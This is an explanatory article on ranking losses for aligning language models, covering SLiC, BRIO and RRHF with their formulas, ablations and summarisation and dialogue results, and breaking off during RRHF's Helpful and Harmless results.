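# Ranking losses for aligning language models: SLiC, RRHF and PRO

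## What supervised fine-tuning does not teach

SLiC, RRHF and PRO train a language model on several responses of differing quality to the same prompt. Google researchers published SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) in 2022, and RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback) and PRO (Preference Ranking Optimization) followed in April and June 2023. Each method raises the probability of the better responses relative to the worse ones with a ranking loss, a training objective that is lower when the model's likelihoods put the responses in the same order as the preference ranking. A second term in the objective keeps the model close to good text. The methods were appealing because they were simpler than reinforcement learning, which developers mostly used at the time to fit models to human preferences. They needed little beyond the tools of ordinary fine-tuning.

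Developers first train a language model to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The model can then continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect prompts, pair each with one good response (an answer, a summary, a translation), and train the model to give that response a high probability.

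### The probability of a whole response

A model generates one token at a time. Given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $|y|$ for the number of tokens. The product of a few hundred numbers below one is minuscule, so in practice everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. That sum is the sequence log-likelihood, and dividing it by the length gives the per-token log-likelihood:

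$$\ell_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \bar\ell_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\ell_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

Sequence log-likelihood and its per-token average can rank responses differently. For both, values closer to zero mean a more probable response. Suppose a ten-token response has probability 0.7 at every token and a twenty-token response has 0.8. The short response has the higher sequence log-likelihood (−3.57 against −4.46), but the long one has the higher per-token average (−0.22 against −0.36). Raw sequence probability favours short text because each extra token multiplies in another factor below one. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) describes this bias and gives division by length as a heuristic but widely used remedy. However, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*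 (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out that models generate text from the undivided probabilities, and that it is unclear how one would sample from the length-normalised ones.

With $y^*$ as the target response, the SFT loss for one prompt is the negative sequence log-likelihood of the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

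Minimising the supervised fine-tuning loss raises the probability of the target token at each position. Because the probabilities over the vocabulary sum to one, the combined probability of the other tokens falls. But the loss has no term for any other response, so it treats a slightly clumsy answer the same as a false or abusive one. How the remaining probability is divided between them depends on pretraining and on what the model generalises from the targets.

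Supervised fine-tuning would teach a model more about ranking responses if each prompt had many targets, because good responses would appear more often than poor ones and their frequencies would provide an ordering. But most datasets have only one target per prompt. *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022), which introduced SLiC, identifies this as the reason models' likelihoods rank responses poorly.

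Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, on only the chosen replies in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people marked the more helpful or harmless of two replies. The log-probability of the rejected replies rose too, roughly in step with that of the chosen ones. Two replies to the same prompt share a topic, a vocabulary and a conversational format, and SFT pulls the model towards all of these. OPT-350M is very small, but Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on preferred responses and also found no significant improvement in how well the models ranked preferred responses above rejected ones.

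### How well likelihood tracked quality

Early evidence came from machine translation. Translation systems commonly use beam search, which extends partial outputs by one token at each step and keeps only the $b$ most probable. A wider beam (a larger $b$) finds outputs with higher probability, so if probability tracked quality, it should also find better translations.

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) found that in almost all cases translation quality fell once beam width passed an optimum, which ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Normalising scores by length improved peak quality for five of the eight language pairs and moved the optimum to between 30 and 50 in most cases, but quality still dropped beyond that. The main cause was that wider beams produced shorter translations.

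Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, replaced beam search with an exact search that finds the model's most probable output. For more than half the sentences in an English–German test set, this output was the empty string. Even a beam of 100 missed this output in most cases, so the system gave usable translations largely because its search was imperfect. An example in *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) lists the ten most probable outputs for one sentence, with the empty translation first and the best candidate tenth.

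Some of this comes from the training data rather than the SFT loss. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) traced part of the decline under wide beams to training examples whose "translation" was a copy of the source sentence. Likelihood measures, at best, how often a text occurs, not how good it is. A sentence has many good translations, which share the probability between them, but only one exact copy, so even a model that matched its training data perfectly might rank the copy above every individual good translation.

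*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) directly tests whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches chat models to rank responses as people do. It uses pairs of responses that people had already ranked and measures how often a model gives the preferred one the higher per-token log-likelihood. LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model from Meta, ordered 45.09% of the pairs correctly, and Alpaca-7B, the same model after SFT on instructions, ordered 45.13% correctly. Chance would give 50%. Models can learn to do better on these pairs, since a separate model trained to score responses on this dataset reached 68.49%, and RRHF training raised Alpaca to 61.75%. The scoring model's result also suggests that the human labels are noisy or hard to predict, so these scores shouldn't be judged against 100%.

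Length also affects these results. Chen and colleagues tested four chat models that had already gone through preference training, including Llama 2 7B Chat. The models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly by sequence log-likelihood, compared with 53% to 54% by per-token log-likelihood. Preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their sequence log-likelihood.

These are old and small models, but newer ones show a related weakness. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) studied models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families on six benchmarks with checkable answers. Across the different prompts of one benchmark, more probable answers were often more likely to be correct. They then drew 32 responses to each prompt and tested whether the same relation held among responses to one prompt. For the Qwen3 models, which had up to 8 billion parameters, the correlations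 scattered symmetrically around zero, with a positive average only on the mathematics benchmark MATH500. Correctness is narrower than human preference, so the result does not carry over directly, but it is relevant because a preference ranking also compares responses to the same prompt.

Two papers give weaker support for the same conclusion. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models and people agreed moderately on the top token but not on the order of the alternatives, and suggests that training on individual target tokens may be one reason. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) concludes that it is better to use a minimum probability to discard bad answers than to maximise probability. Its evidence is that a probability cutoff classified answers less accurately once it rose past a certain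 level. This is weak support, because any cutoff set too high will reject good answers.

### Preference data, reward models and reinforcement learning

To learn to order responses, a model needs training data with more than one response for the same prompt. The simplest form is the preference pair: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, that the responses may come from the starting model or from human annotators. Most datasets record only a single rater's choice or the majority verdict, so a narrow split and a unanimous vote look identical. A ranking of $k$ responses from best to worst contains $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so a ranking of four contains six.

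The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns such comparisons into numbers. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the scores fix the probability of a rater choosing one response over another. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ as the scores of $y_1$ and $y_2$, that probability is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

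Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

A reward model estimates these scores. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, and developers train it on human comparisons by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

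averaged over the pairs, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's own parameters. After training it can score new responses without a human rater, though only as a proxy for one.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This leaves the language model's parameters unchanged, but generation takes $n$ times as much computation for every request.

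Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pays the cost during training instead. The aim is to find parameters that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\ell_\theta(y \mid x) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

where $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ is the sequence log-likelihood under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. The average difference between the two log-likelihoods is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without this penalty, training can drift towards text that the reward model overrates.

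The difficulty is that $y$ is sampled from the model, and gradients do not pass through the discrete step of picking a token. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm, learns by trial and error instead. The language model generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the KL penalty reduces the score. Another network, the value model, predicts the expected score at each point in the text. PPO raises the probability of tokens when the outcome is better than predicted and lowers it when the outcome is worse. A clipping rule limits the size of each update, and the cycle repeats with new samples.

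PPO keeps four models in memory during training: the language model (the "policy"), the value model, the reward model and the reference model. Sometimes the value model is only an extra output layer on another network. Yuan and colleagues list this memory load and the large number of settings to tune among PPO's drawbacks.

PPO also did little to improve how the model's likelihoods ordered responses. In the RRHF test, Alpaca ordered 46.03% of the human-ranked pairs correctly after PPO, less than one percentage point more than before, although its own responses earned higher rewards. A model can evidently learn to generate better text without learning to rank text from other sources, and Chen and colleagues say they do not treat ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality.

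### Ranking losses on the model's own likelihoods

A more direct approach scores a response $y$ by its log-likelihood under the language model, $s(y)$, taken over the whole sequence or per token. Computing $s(y)$ for an existing text takes an ordinary pass through the network and is differentiable, so this approach avoids the obstacle that made reinforcement learning necessary. It still requires a choice of loss, and three are common in this literature.

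The hinge loss asks for a lead of at least some margin $\delta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - (s(y_w) - s(y_l))\big)$$

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least $\delta$, and it increases linearly as the lead falls below $\delta$. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by this margin therefore have no further influence on training.

The logistic loss is the reward model's loss with likelihoods in place of rewards:

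$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logistic}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

The logistic loss never quite reaches zero. When the preferred response's score leads by 2, the logistic loss is 0.13, while a hinge loss with margin 1 is already zero. When it trails by 2, the logistic loss is 2.13 and the hinge loss is 3. The logistic loss therefore keeps pushing the scores of correctly ordered pairs apart, though more and more weakly as the lead grows.

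The softmax loss takes a whole set of $k$ responses, with $y_1$ the best:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{softmax}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(y_1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s(y_j)}}$$

The fraction is the best response's share of the exponentiated scores. Training raises that share and pushes down the highest-scoring of the other responses the most. The formula reduces to the logistic loss when there are only two responses. When there are more, it separates the best response from the others but does not rank the others.

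None of the three is safe alone, because each depends only on differences between scores. Training can lower the loss by making the better response less probable, provided the worse one falls further, and the lost probability then goes to texts that nobody has ranked, some of which may be gibberish. Hence the regularisation term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

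The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the regularization term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$. This term is usually either the SFT loss on a good response, which keeps that response probable, or a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

In principle, a ranking loss replaces the sampling loop and the value model with a few lines added to an SFT script. It is harder to tell from the formulas whether this gives up something important. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, Lambert considers whether alignment needs value functions and policy gradients, and calls the question overly simplistic when put that bluntly. SLiC, RRHF and PRO nonetheless test whether a model can learn from comparisons without reinforcement learning.

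## Ranking losses in summarisation, 2022: BRIO and SLiC

A ranking loss needs several responses to the same prompt and a ranking of them. Summarisation researchers could get both without collecting human judgements. Their datasets pair each article with a reference summary, and a fine-tuned model can generate many candidate summaries of the same article. An automatic metric can then rank the candidates by their similarity to the reference. The usual metric is ROUGE, which scores overlap from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

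Researchers had already trained models on whole outputs before 2022. Some had used reinforcement learning to maximise ROUGE directly, though according to Zhao and colleagues, one such attempt in 2018 produced summaries that were not always readable. Others had used margin losses on the model's likelihoods, but many of these losses only required the reference (or a stand-in for it) to score above every other candidate, and did not rank the other candidates against each other.

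### BRIO

In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) first tested whether BART, a pretrained model with about 400 million parameters, gave better summaries higher probability. They used a version fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news articles with short highlights. For each article, they generated candidate summaries and selected the best and worst by ROUGE. The best averaged a ROUGE-1 score of 53.99 and the worst 33.48, yet BART gave the better one the higher probability in only 54.80% of cases. BRIO training raised this to 79.63%.

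The method starts by generating 16 candidates per article with diverse beam search, a form of beam search that forces groups of candidates to differ from one another. ROUGE sorts them from the best, $y_1$, to the worst, $y_{16}$. The model's own score for a candidate is its sequence log-likelihood divided by a power of its length:

$$s(y) = \frac{\ell_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the plain sequence log-likelihood, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is the per-token average. The ranking loss then adds up a hinge loss for every pair of candidates:

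$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}} = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; (j-i)\,\delta - (s(y_i) - s(y_j))\big)$$

Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs. BRIO's margin grows with the distance in rank, so each candidate needs a lead of $\delta$ over the next, and the best needs a lead of $15\delta$ over the worst. The margin depends only on rank, so the third candidate needs the same lead over the fourth whether their ROUGE scores differ by a tenth of a point or by ten points. RRHF, in April 2023, kept the sum over pairs but dropped the margin.

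On CNN/DailyMail the margin $\delta$ was 0.001. The scores were also small because $\alpha$ was 2, so each summary's log-likelihood was divided by the square of its length. For two summaries of 70 tokens each, a lead of 0.001 in $s$ is a lead of 4.9 in sequence log-likelihood, so the better summary has to be about 130 times as probable as the next one in the ranking.

The full objective adds this to the supervised fine-tuning loss on the reference summary:

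$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{list}}$$

BRIO raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail from BART's 44.29 to 47.78, a record at the time. On XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, it started from PEGASUS, a model that Google pretrained for summarisation, and raised the score from 47.46 to 49.07. On New York Times articles, it raised the score from 55.78 to 57.75.

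The weight $\gamma$ was 100 in all these runs, so the ranking loss was a substantial part of the training objective. On CNN/DailyMail, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 100 steadily improved ROUGE-1 from 45.08 to 47.78, but at 1,000 the score fell to 46.83. Liu and colleagues also trained a model with the ranking loss alone. They report that it could no longer generate summaries, so they used it only to choose among BART's candidates. Its choices scored well on CNN/DailyMail (47.28 ROUGE-1) but barely improved on BART for the New York Times articles (55.98).

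BRIO also benefited from wider beams, which hurt ordinary models. When the beam widened from 4 to 100, BART's ROUGE-1 fell from 44.29 to 42.79, while BRIO's rose from 47.78 to 48.23. This improvement came from a better but still rough ranking of candidates. Across 16 candidates per article, the average rank correlation between the model's score and ROUGE-1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match.

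Training on bad candidates can help a model avoid noise in the reference summaries. In CNN/DailyMail, the phrase "click here", left over from web links, appears in 331 of the 11,490 test references. Supervised fine-tuning on the references can only teach a model to imitate such noise, and BART produced the phrase in 96 summaries. BRIO never did, probably because candidates with the phrase rarely matched the reference well and so ranked low.

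Liu and colleagues used ROUGE both to rank the training candidates and to evaluate the results, so the gain might have come from exploiting the metric. To test this, they trained another model on candidates ranked by BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal representations instead of exact words. That model scored 47.53 on ROUGE-1, nearly as high as the one trained on ROUGE rankings. BRIO is therefore unlikely to have only exploited a flaw specific to ROUGE, though both metrics compare a candidate with the same reference.

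### How SLiC works

SLiC followed in September 2022, and Zhao and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR the next year. It has the same overall plan as BRIO but sorts the candidates differently, and the paper compares several losses under similar conditions. Zhao and colleagues call the extra training stage "calibration" because it adjusts the likelihoods to fit the quality of the texts.

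First, the fine-tuned model generates candidates for the prompts in its own training set, usually 15 per prompt by beam search. It does this once, before the new training starts, whereas reinforcement learning generates text throughout training.

Next, each candidate $\hat y$ gets a similarity score against the target $y^*$. SLiC takes this from the decoder states, the vectors that the model computes at each token just before predicting the next one. Write $\hat e_{i:i+n}$ for the states of $n$ consecutive tokens in the candidate and $e^*_{j:j+n}$ for those in the target. The dot products below are cosine similarities:

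$$P_n = \frac{1}{|\hat y|} \sum_i \max_j\; \hat e_{i:i+n} \cdot e^*_{j:j+n}, \qquad R_n = \frac{1}{|y^*|} \sum_j \max_i\; \hat e_{i:i+n} \cdot e^*_{j:j+n}$$

$$q(\hat y) = \sum_{n \in \{1,2,4,8\}} \frac{2 P_n R_n}{P_n + R_n}$$

$P_n$ matches each span of the candidate with the closest span in the target, so it is low when the candidate contains material that the target lacks. $R_n$ matches each span of the target with the closest span in the candidate, so it is low when the candidate leaves something out. The score $q$ combines the two for spans of one, two, four and eight tokens. Zhao and colleagues give three reasons for using $q$. First, it needs no extra model and little computation. Second, it differs from the metrics used to judge the final summaries, which lowers the risk of training the model to exploit those metrics' flaws. Third, the decoder states depend on the source document,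 while ROUGE compares only the two summaries.

Finally, the model continues training from its fine-tuned parameters on one of four calibration losses plus a weighted regularisation term. With $\hat y_+$ for the candidate more similar to the target and $\hat y_-$ for the less similar one, the rank loss is the plain hinge loss on sequence log-likelihoods:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \ell_\theta(\hat y_+ \mid x) + \ell_\theta(\hat y_- \mid x)\big)$$

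SLiC draws the pair at random from the candidates during training. It does not divide log-probabilities by length, so the margin $\delta$ is a difference in log-probability between whole summaries. The final experiments used $\delta = 10$, so the loss reached zero only when the better candidate was at least $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as the worse one. For 50-token summaries, this is an average difference in log-probability of 0.2 per token.

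The margin loss makes the required lead proportional to the difference in similarity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta\,(q(\hat y_+) - q(\hat y_-)) - \ell_\theta(\hat y_+ \mid x) + \ell_\theta(\hat y_- \mid x)\big)$$

Two candidates of nearly equal quality then need only a small gap. The list rank loss is BRIO's, without the division by length, for candidates sorted from best to worst:

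$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{list rank}} = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; \delta\,(j-i) - \ell_\theta(\hat y_i \mid x) + \ell_\theta(\hat y_j \mid x)\big)$$

The expected reward loss has no margin at all:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\sum_i q(\hat y_i)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(\hat y_i \mid x)}{\sum_j \pi_\theta(\hat y_j \mid x)}$$

The fraction is a candidate's share of the probability the model gives to the whole set, so the sum is the candidates' average similarity, weighted by those shares. If two candidates have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 and shares of 30% and 70%, the weighted average is 0.62, and training can raise it towards 0.9 by shifting probability to the first candidate.

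Comparing the four losses helps show whether the size of a quality difference matters or only its direction, and whether a model learns more from a whole list than from a pair. Training on pairs takes less memory than training on whole lists.

For the regularisation term, SLiC uses either $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ on the target, also called cross-entropy, or a KL divergence from the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\text{ft}}$:

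$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y^*_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y^*_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ft}}(v \mid x, y^*_{<t})}$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The formula printed in the paper includes only the target token's term from the inner sum. This is probably shorthand, since the text describes a distance between distributions. If the formula were used as printed, that term would be lowest when the target token had about 37% of its old probability, although its purpose is to keep the new distribution close to the old one.

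### Which choices mattered

Zhao and colleagues tested each choice with a PEGASUS model of about 500 million parameters on four summarisation datasets: CNN/DailyMail, XSum, RedditTIFU-long (personal stories from Reddit) and SAMSum (chat dialogues). They took the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L on each dataset's validation data, then averaged the four results. The gains below are relative to the fine-tuned model.

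| Choice | Option | Gain over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss | Rank | 4.27% |
| | Margin | 3.63% |
| | List rank | 3.49% |
| | Expected reward | 3.47% |
| Regularisation term | None | 3.48% |
| | Cross-entropy | 4.06% |
| | KL divergence | 4.09% |
| Similarity score | ROUGE | 3.26% |
| | Decoder states | 3.20% |
| | Token embeddings | 1.64% |
| Source of candidates | Beam search | 3.70% |
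| | Nucleus sampling | 3.51% |
| | Diverse beam search | 3.26% |
| Starting checkpoint | Best ROUGE | 3.96% |
| | Best perplexity | 4.93% |

The baseline average is about 32 points, so the largest gain from any of the four losses is roughly 1.4 points. Gains are comparable only within a group, because other settings changed between groups. For example, the rank loss with cross-entropy appears twice, with gains of 4.27% and 4.06%. The researchers tuned the learning rate and the margin for each loss when comparing losses, but held both fixed when comparing regularisation terms. The difference of 0.21 percentage points comes entirely from RedditTIFU. It is larger than the differences between the margin, list rank and expected reward losses, so the order of those three means little.

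The rank loss leads by more, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the relative order of candidates matters more than the absolute value of their similarity. On RedditTIFU, though, it had the lowest ROUGE-1 of the four losses. Still, the result suggests that using a single random pair with a fixed margin loses nothing important compared with using all the pairs in a list.

About 85% of the gain remained without any regularisation term. In BRIO, by contrast, the model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer generate. Neither paper establishes why the results differ. The two methods differ in length normalisation, in how many pairs they compare at once and in how far training moves the model, any of which might explain it. The results for the KL term also call for some caution, because the three RedditTIFU scores match those without regularisation to the second decimal, which may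 be a copying error.

Sorting candidates by decoder states worked about as well as sorting them by ROUGE, even though ROUGE was the evaluation metric. Replacing the decoder states with plain token embeddings, which don't depend on context, halved the gain. The choice of starting checkpoint mattered more than the choice of loss. Starting from the fine-tuned checkpoint with the best perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the reference text token by token) instead of the one with the best ROUGE added nearly one percentage point.

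### Beam size, length and scale

SLiC largely removed the need for the fixes that summarisation systems then relied on during generation, such as a carefully chosen beam size, length normalisation and rules against repetition.

As the beam widened from one candidate to 20, the fine-tuned 500M model's ROUGE-1 score on RedditTIFU fell from 27.78 to 24.10, while the calibrated model's stayed at about 30. On CNN/DailyMail, the calibrated model's score rose from 45.72 to 46.90, while the fine-tuned model's fell from 45.11 to 44.33. Zhao and colleagues describe the calibrated model's improvement as monotonic, but its RedditTIFU score peaks at ten candidates and then dips.

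Calibration largely removed the need for length normalisation. Without length normalisation, the fine-tuned model's average score fell by 5.15%, and its ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail dropped from 44.74 to 39.37. The calibrated model beat the fine-tuned baseline by 3.31% without length normalisation and by 3.42% with it. This is probably because summaries that stop too early resemble the target less, so calibration makes them less likely and the model no longer needs a correction for favouring short texts.

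Calibration also reduced repetition. On RedditTIFU, with length normalisation, 0.90% of the fine-tuned model's summaries contained an immediately repeated word or phrase, compared with 0.12% of the calibrated model's. Without length normalisation, the calibrated model's rate fell to 0.03%. The rate in the reference summaries was 0.09%. All these rates are low, so the benefit for summarisation is minor.

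Zhao and colleagues then repeated the training at four model sizes, using the expected reward loss. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores before and after calibration, with a beam size of five.

| Parameters | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | RedditTIFU | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50M | 42.92 → 45.12 | 41.87 → 42.88 | 24.41 → 27.49 | 50.52 → 51.53 |
| 200M | 44.08 → 46.18 | 45.65 → 46.04 | 26.61 → 28.51 | 52.48 → 53.79 |
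| 500M | 44.78 → 46.55 | 47.26 → 47.88 | 26.85 → 29.83 | 53.94 → 54.61 |
| 2B | 45.40 → 47.08 | 48.94 → 49.56 | 27.86 → 30.65 | 53.98 → 55.46 |

The paper reports no obvious sign of diminishing returns as model size increases. The absolute gain was somewhat smaller at 2 billion parameters than at 50 million on three of the datasets and larger on SAMSum, so the claim is fair for this range. But 2 billion parameters is now small, and the results can't show what would happen in models hundreds of times larger.

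On CNN/DailyMail, the calibrated 200M model scored higher than the fine-tuned 2B model. On XSum, even the calibrated 500M model scored lower than the fine-tuned 2B model, perhaps because one-sentence summaries leave less for better ranking to improve.

For the final test, the researchers combined their recommended options: the checkpoint with the best perplexity, candidates from beam search, the rank loss and the KL term. They applied these to a 2-billion-parameter model with more pretraining, on eight tasks covering summarisation, question answering, question generation and turning structured data into text. Scores improved on every task. ROUGE-1 rose from 44.31 to 47.97 on CNN/DailyMail and from 28.73 to 32.03 on RedditTIFU, but only from 49.57 to 49.77 on XSum. Still, the XSum model scored 27.09 on ROUGE-2, matching the 27.1 of a 268-billion-parameter model. On CNN/DailyMail, the model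 beat BRIO by only 0.19 points of ROUGE-1, despite being several times as large.

### What ROUGE cannot show

Neither paper reports a human evaluation, so these results show only that the summaries came closer to one reference text. A reader may not notice the difference, or may prefer the summary that scored lower.

Small improvements are hard to confirm with human evaluation. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had annotators check, fact by fact, how much of each reference summary appeared in the output of various systems. They then calculated how often a study of a given size would detect a real difference between two systems. Studies with 50 to 100 articles, the usual size, had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when the systems were more than five points apart on ROUGE-1 recall. For a gap of one or two points, the chance was about 20% with 100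 articles and about 50% with 500. Most of the gains from BRIO and SLiC fall below five points, so a typical human study could easily have missed them. ROUGE can also hide differences in length. In the same study, one system wrote summaries about 40% longer than another with a very similar score.

Large differences in ROUGE also proved an unreliable guide to human preference, although researchers had until then treated gaps of five points or more as a fair one. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared summaries of 100 recent CNN articles and 100 recent BBC articles by BRIO, another fine-tuned model and OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 was given only an instruction to summarise the article in a set number of sentences. Three people judged the summaries of each article, and they overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's. But on the standard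 datasets, GPT-3 scored on average about seven ROUGE-L points lower than the best fine-tuned models.

This shows that a high ROUGE score partly reflects how well a model has copied the habits of a dataset. It doesn't show that BRIO's ranking loss failed, because GPT-3 was more than 400 times as large as BRIO and the study didn't compare BRIO with BART. Human preferences have weaknesses too. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues found that models like GPT-3 did better than small fine-tuned models when annotators judged summaries without a reference, and worse when they compared them with one. Judgements without a reference largely followed the annotators' general tastes, which favoured longer summaries whatever the article was about.

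Changing the similarity score does not help when the reference is poor. XSum uses the first sentence of each article as the reference summary and the rest as the input, so the reference sometimes contains facts that the input doesn't support. Ranking candidates by their similarity to that reference can therefore reward unsupported claims. *BRIDO* (2025) keeps BRIO's loss but ranks candidates by their similarity to one another, to reduce such claims. The idea is plausible because an invented detail is less likely to appear in many candidates, but a candidate with a mistake that most others share would still rank well.

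The 2022 version of SLiC also needs a target for every prompt, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that good targets are not always available. An open-ended request to a chatbot has no single right answer to measure similarity against. In *SLiC-HF* (May 2023), Zhao and colleagues applied the loss to human preferences instead.

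## RRHF, April 2023: ranking responses from any source

RRHF applied a ranking loss to open-ended chat a month before SLiC-HF appeared. It needs a score for each response but no target text, and the responses can come from the model itself, other models or people. Yuan and colleagues, at Alibaba and Tsinghua University, wanted a method as easy to run as SFT.

### The algorithm

Training starts with $k$ responses to each prompt $x$. A reward model or a human annotator gives each response $y_i$ a score $r_i$. The language model then computes the per-token log-likelihood of every response, and the ranking loss adds up a hinge loss over all pairs:

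$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max\big(0,\; \bar\ell_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \bar\ell_\theta(y_j \mid x)\big)$$

In each pair $y_i$ is the worse response. If the model already gives it the lower per-token log-likelihood, the pair adds nothing to the loss. Otherwise the pair adds the amount by which the worse response leads. RRHF then adds the SFT loss on the highest-scoring response, $y_{b}$:

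$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} - \ell_\theta(y_{b} \mid x)$$

With only one response per prompt, RRHF has no pairs to rank and reduces to ordinary SFT. If people provide the scores, the ranking loss in effect trains the language model as a reward model whose score for a response is its per-token log-likelihood.

RRHF uses BRIO's ranking loss without the rank-based margin. Yuan and colleagues dropped the margin because it took too long to tune and because they thought distances in rank meant little for their data, and they report good results without it. Without a margin, however, the hinge loss is zero as soon as two responses are equally likely. It can correct a wrong order, but any real lead has to come from the SFT term, which keeps raising the probability of the best response.

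They also tried giving the ranking loss a weight of 10 or 100, as BRIO did, and got worse results. The two terms are less evenly balanced than they appear in the formula, because the SFT term is a sum over tokens while the ranking loss uses averages. In a response of 100 tokens, the gradient from one misordered pair on each token's log-probability is a hundredth the size of the gradient from the SFT term. The ranking loss therefore matters mostly for the other responses, which the SFT term doesn't include. Code that averages the SFT term over tokens would give the ranking loss much more relative weight.

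RRHF also omits two of PPO's four models. It needs no value model because it directly compares several responses to the same prompt. It uses only the order of the scores because a reward model's scale may differ from prompt to prompt.

PPO needs the reference model to compute its KL penalty, and Yuan and colleagues say only that RRHF does not need the penalty. This is probably because the responses are fixed before training and the SFT term trains the model to imitate one of them, so the model is unlikely to drift towards text that the reward model overrates.

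If the reward model scores all the responses in advance, only the language model has to be in memory during training; otherwise, both models do. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that RRHF avoids reinforcement learning but still relies on a reward model to rank the responses. Human rankings could replace the reward model, but RRHF's main experiments did not use them that way.

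### Results on Helpful and Harmless

The main experiments trained 7-billion-parameter models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. Each prompt had six responses. The starting model generated four by beam search, and the other two were the preferred and rejected replies in the dataset. A public reward model, trained on the same dataset, scored all six. Generating the responses took four to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, and training took about as long.

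The table gives mean reward on test prompts. All scores are negative, and higher is better. For comparison, the preferred replies in the dataset averaged −1.24 and the rejected ones −1.48.

| Starting model | Before training | After PPO | After RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.02 |
| Alpaca with SFT on preferred replies | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |

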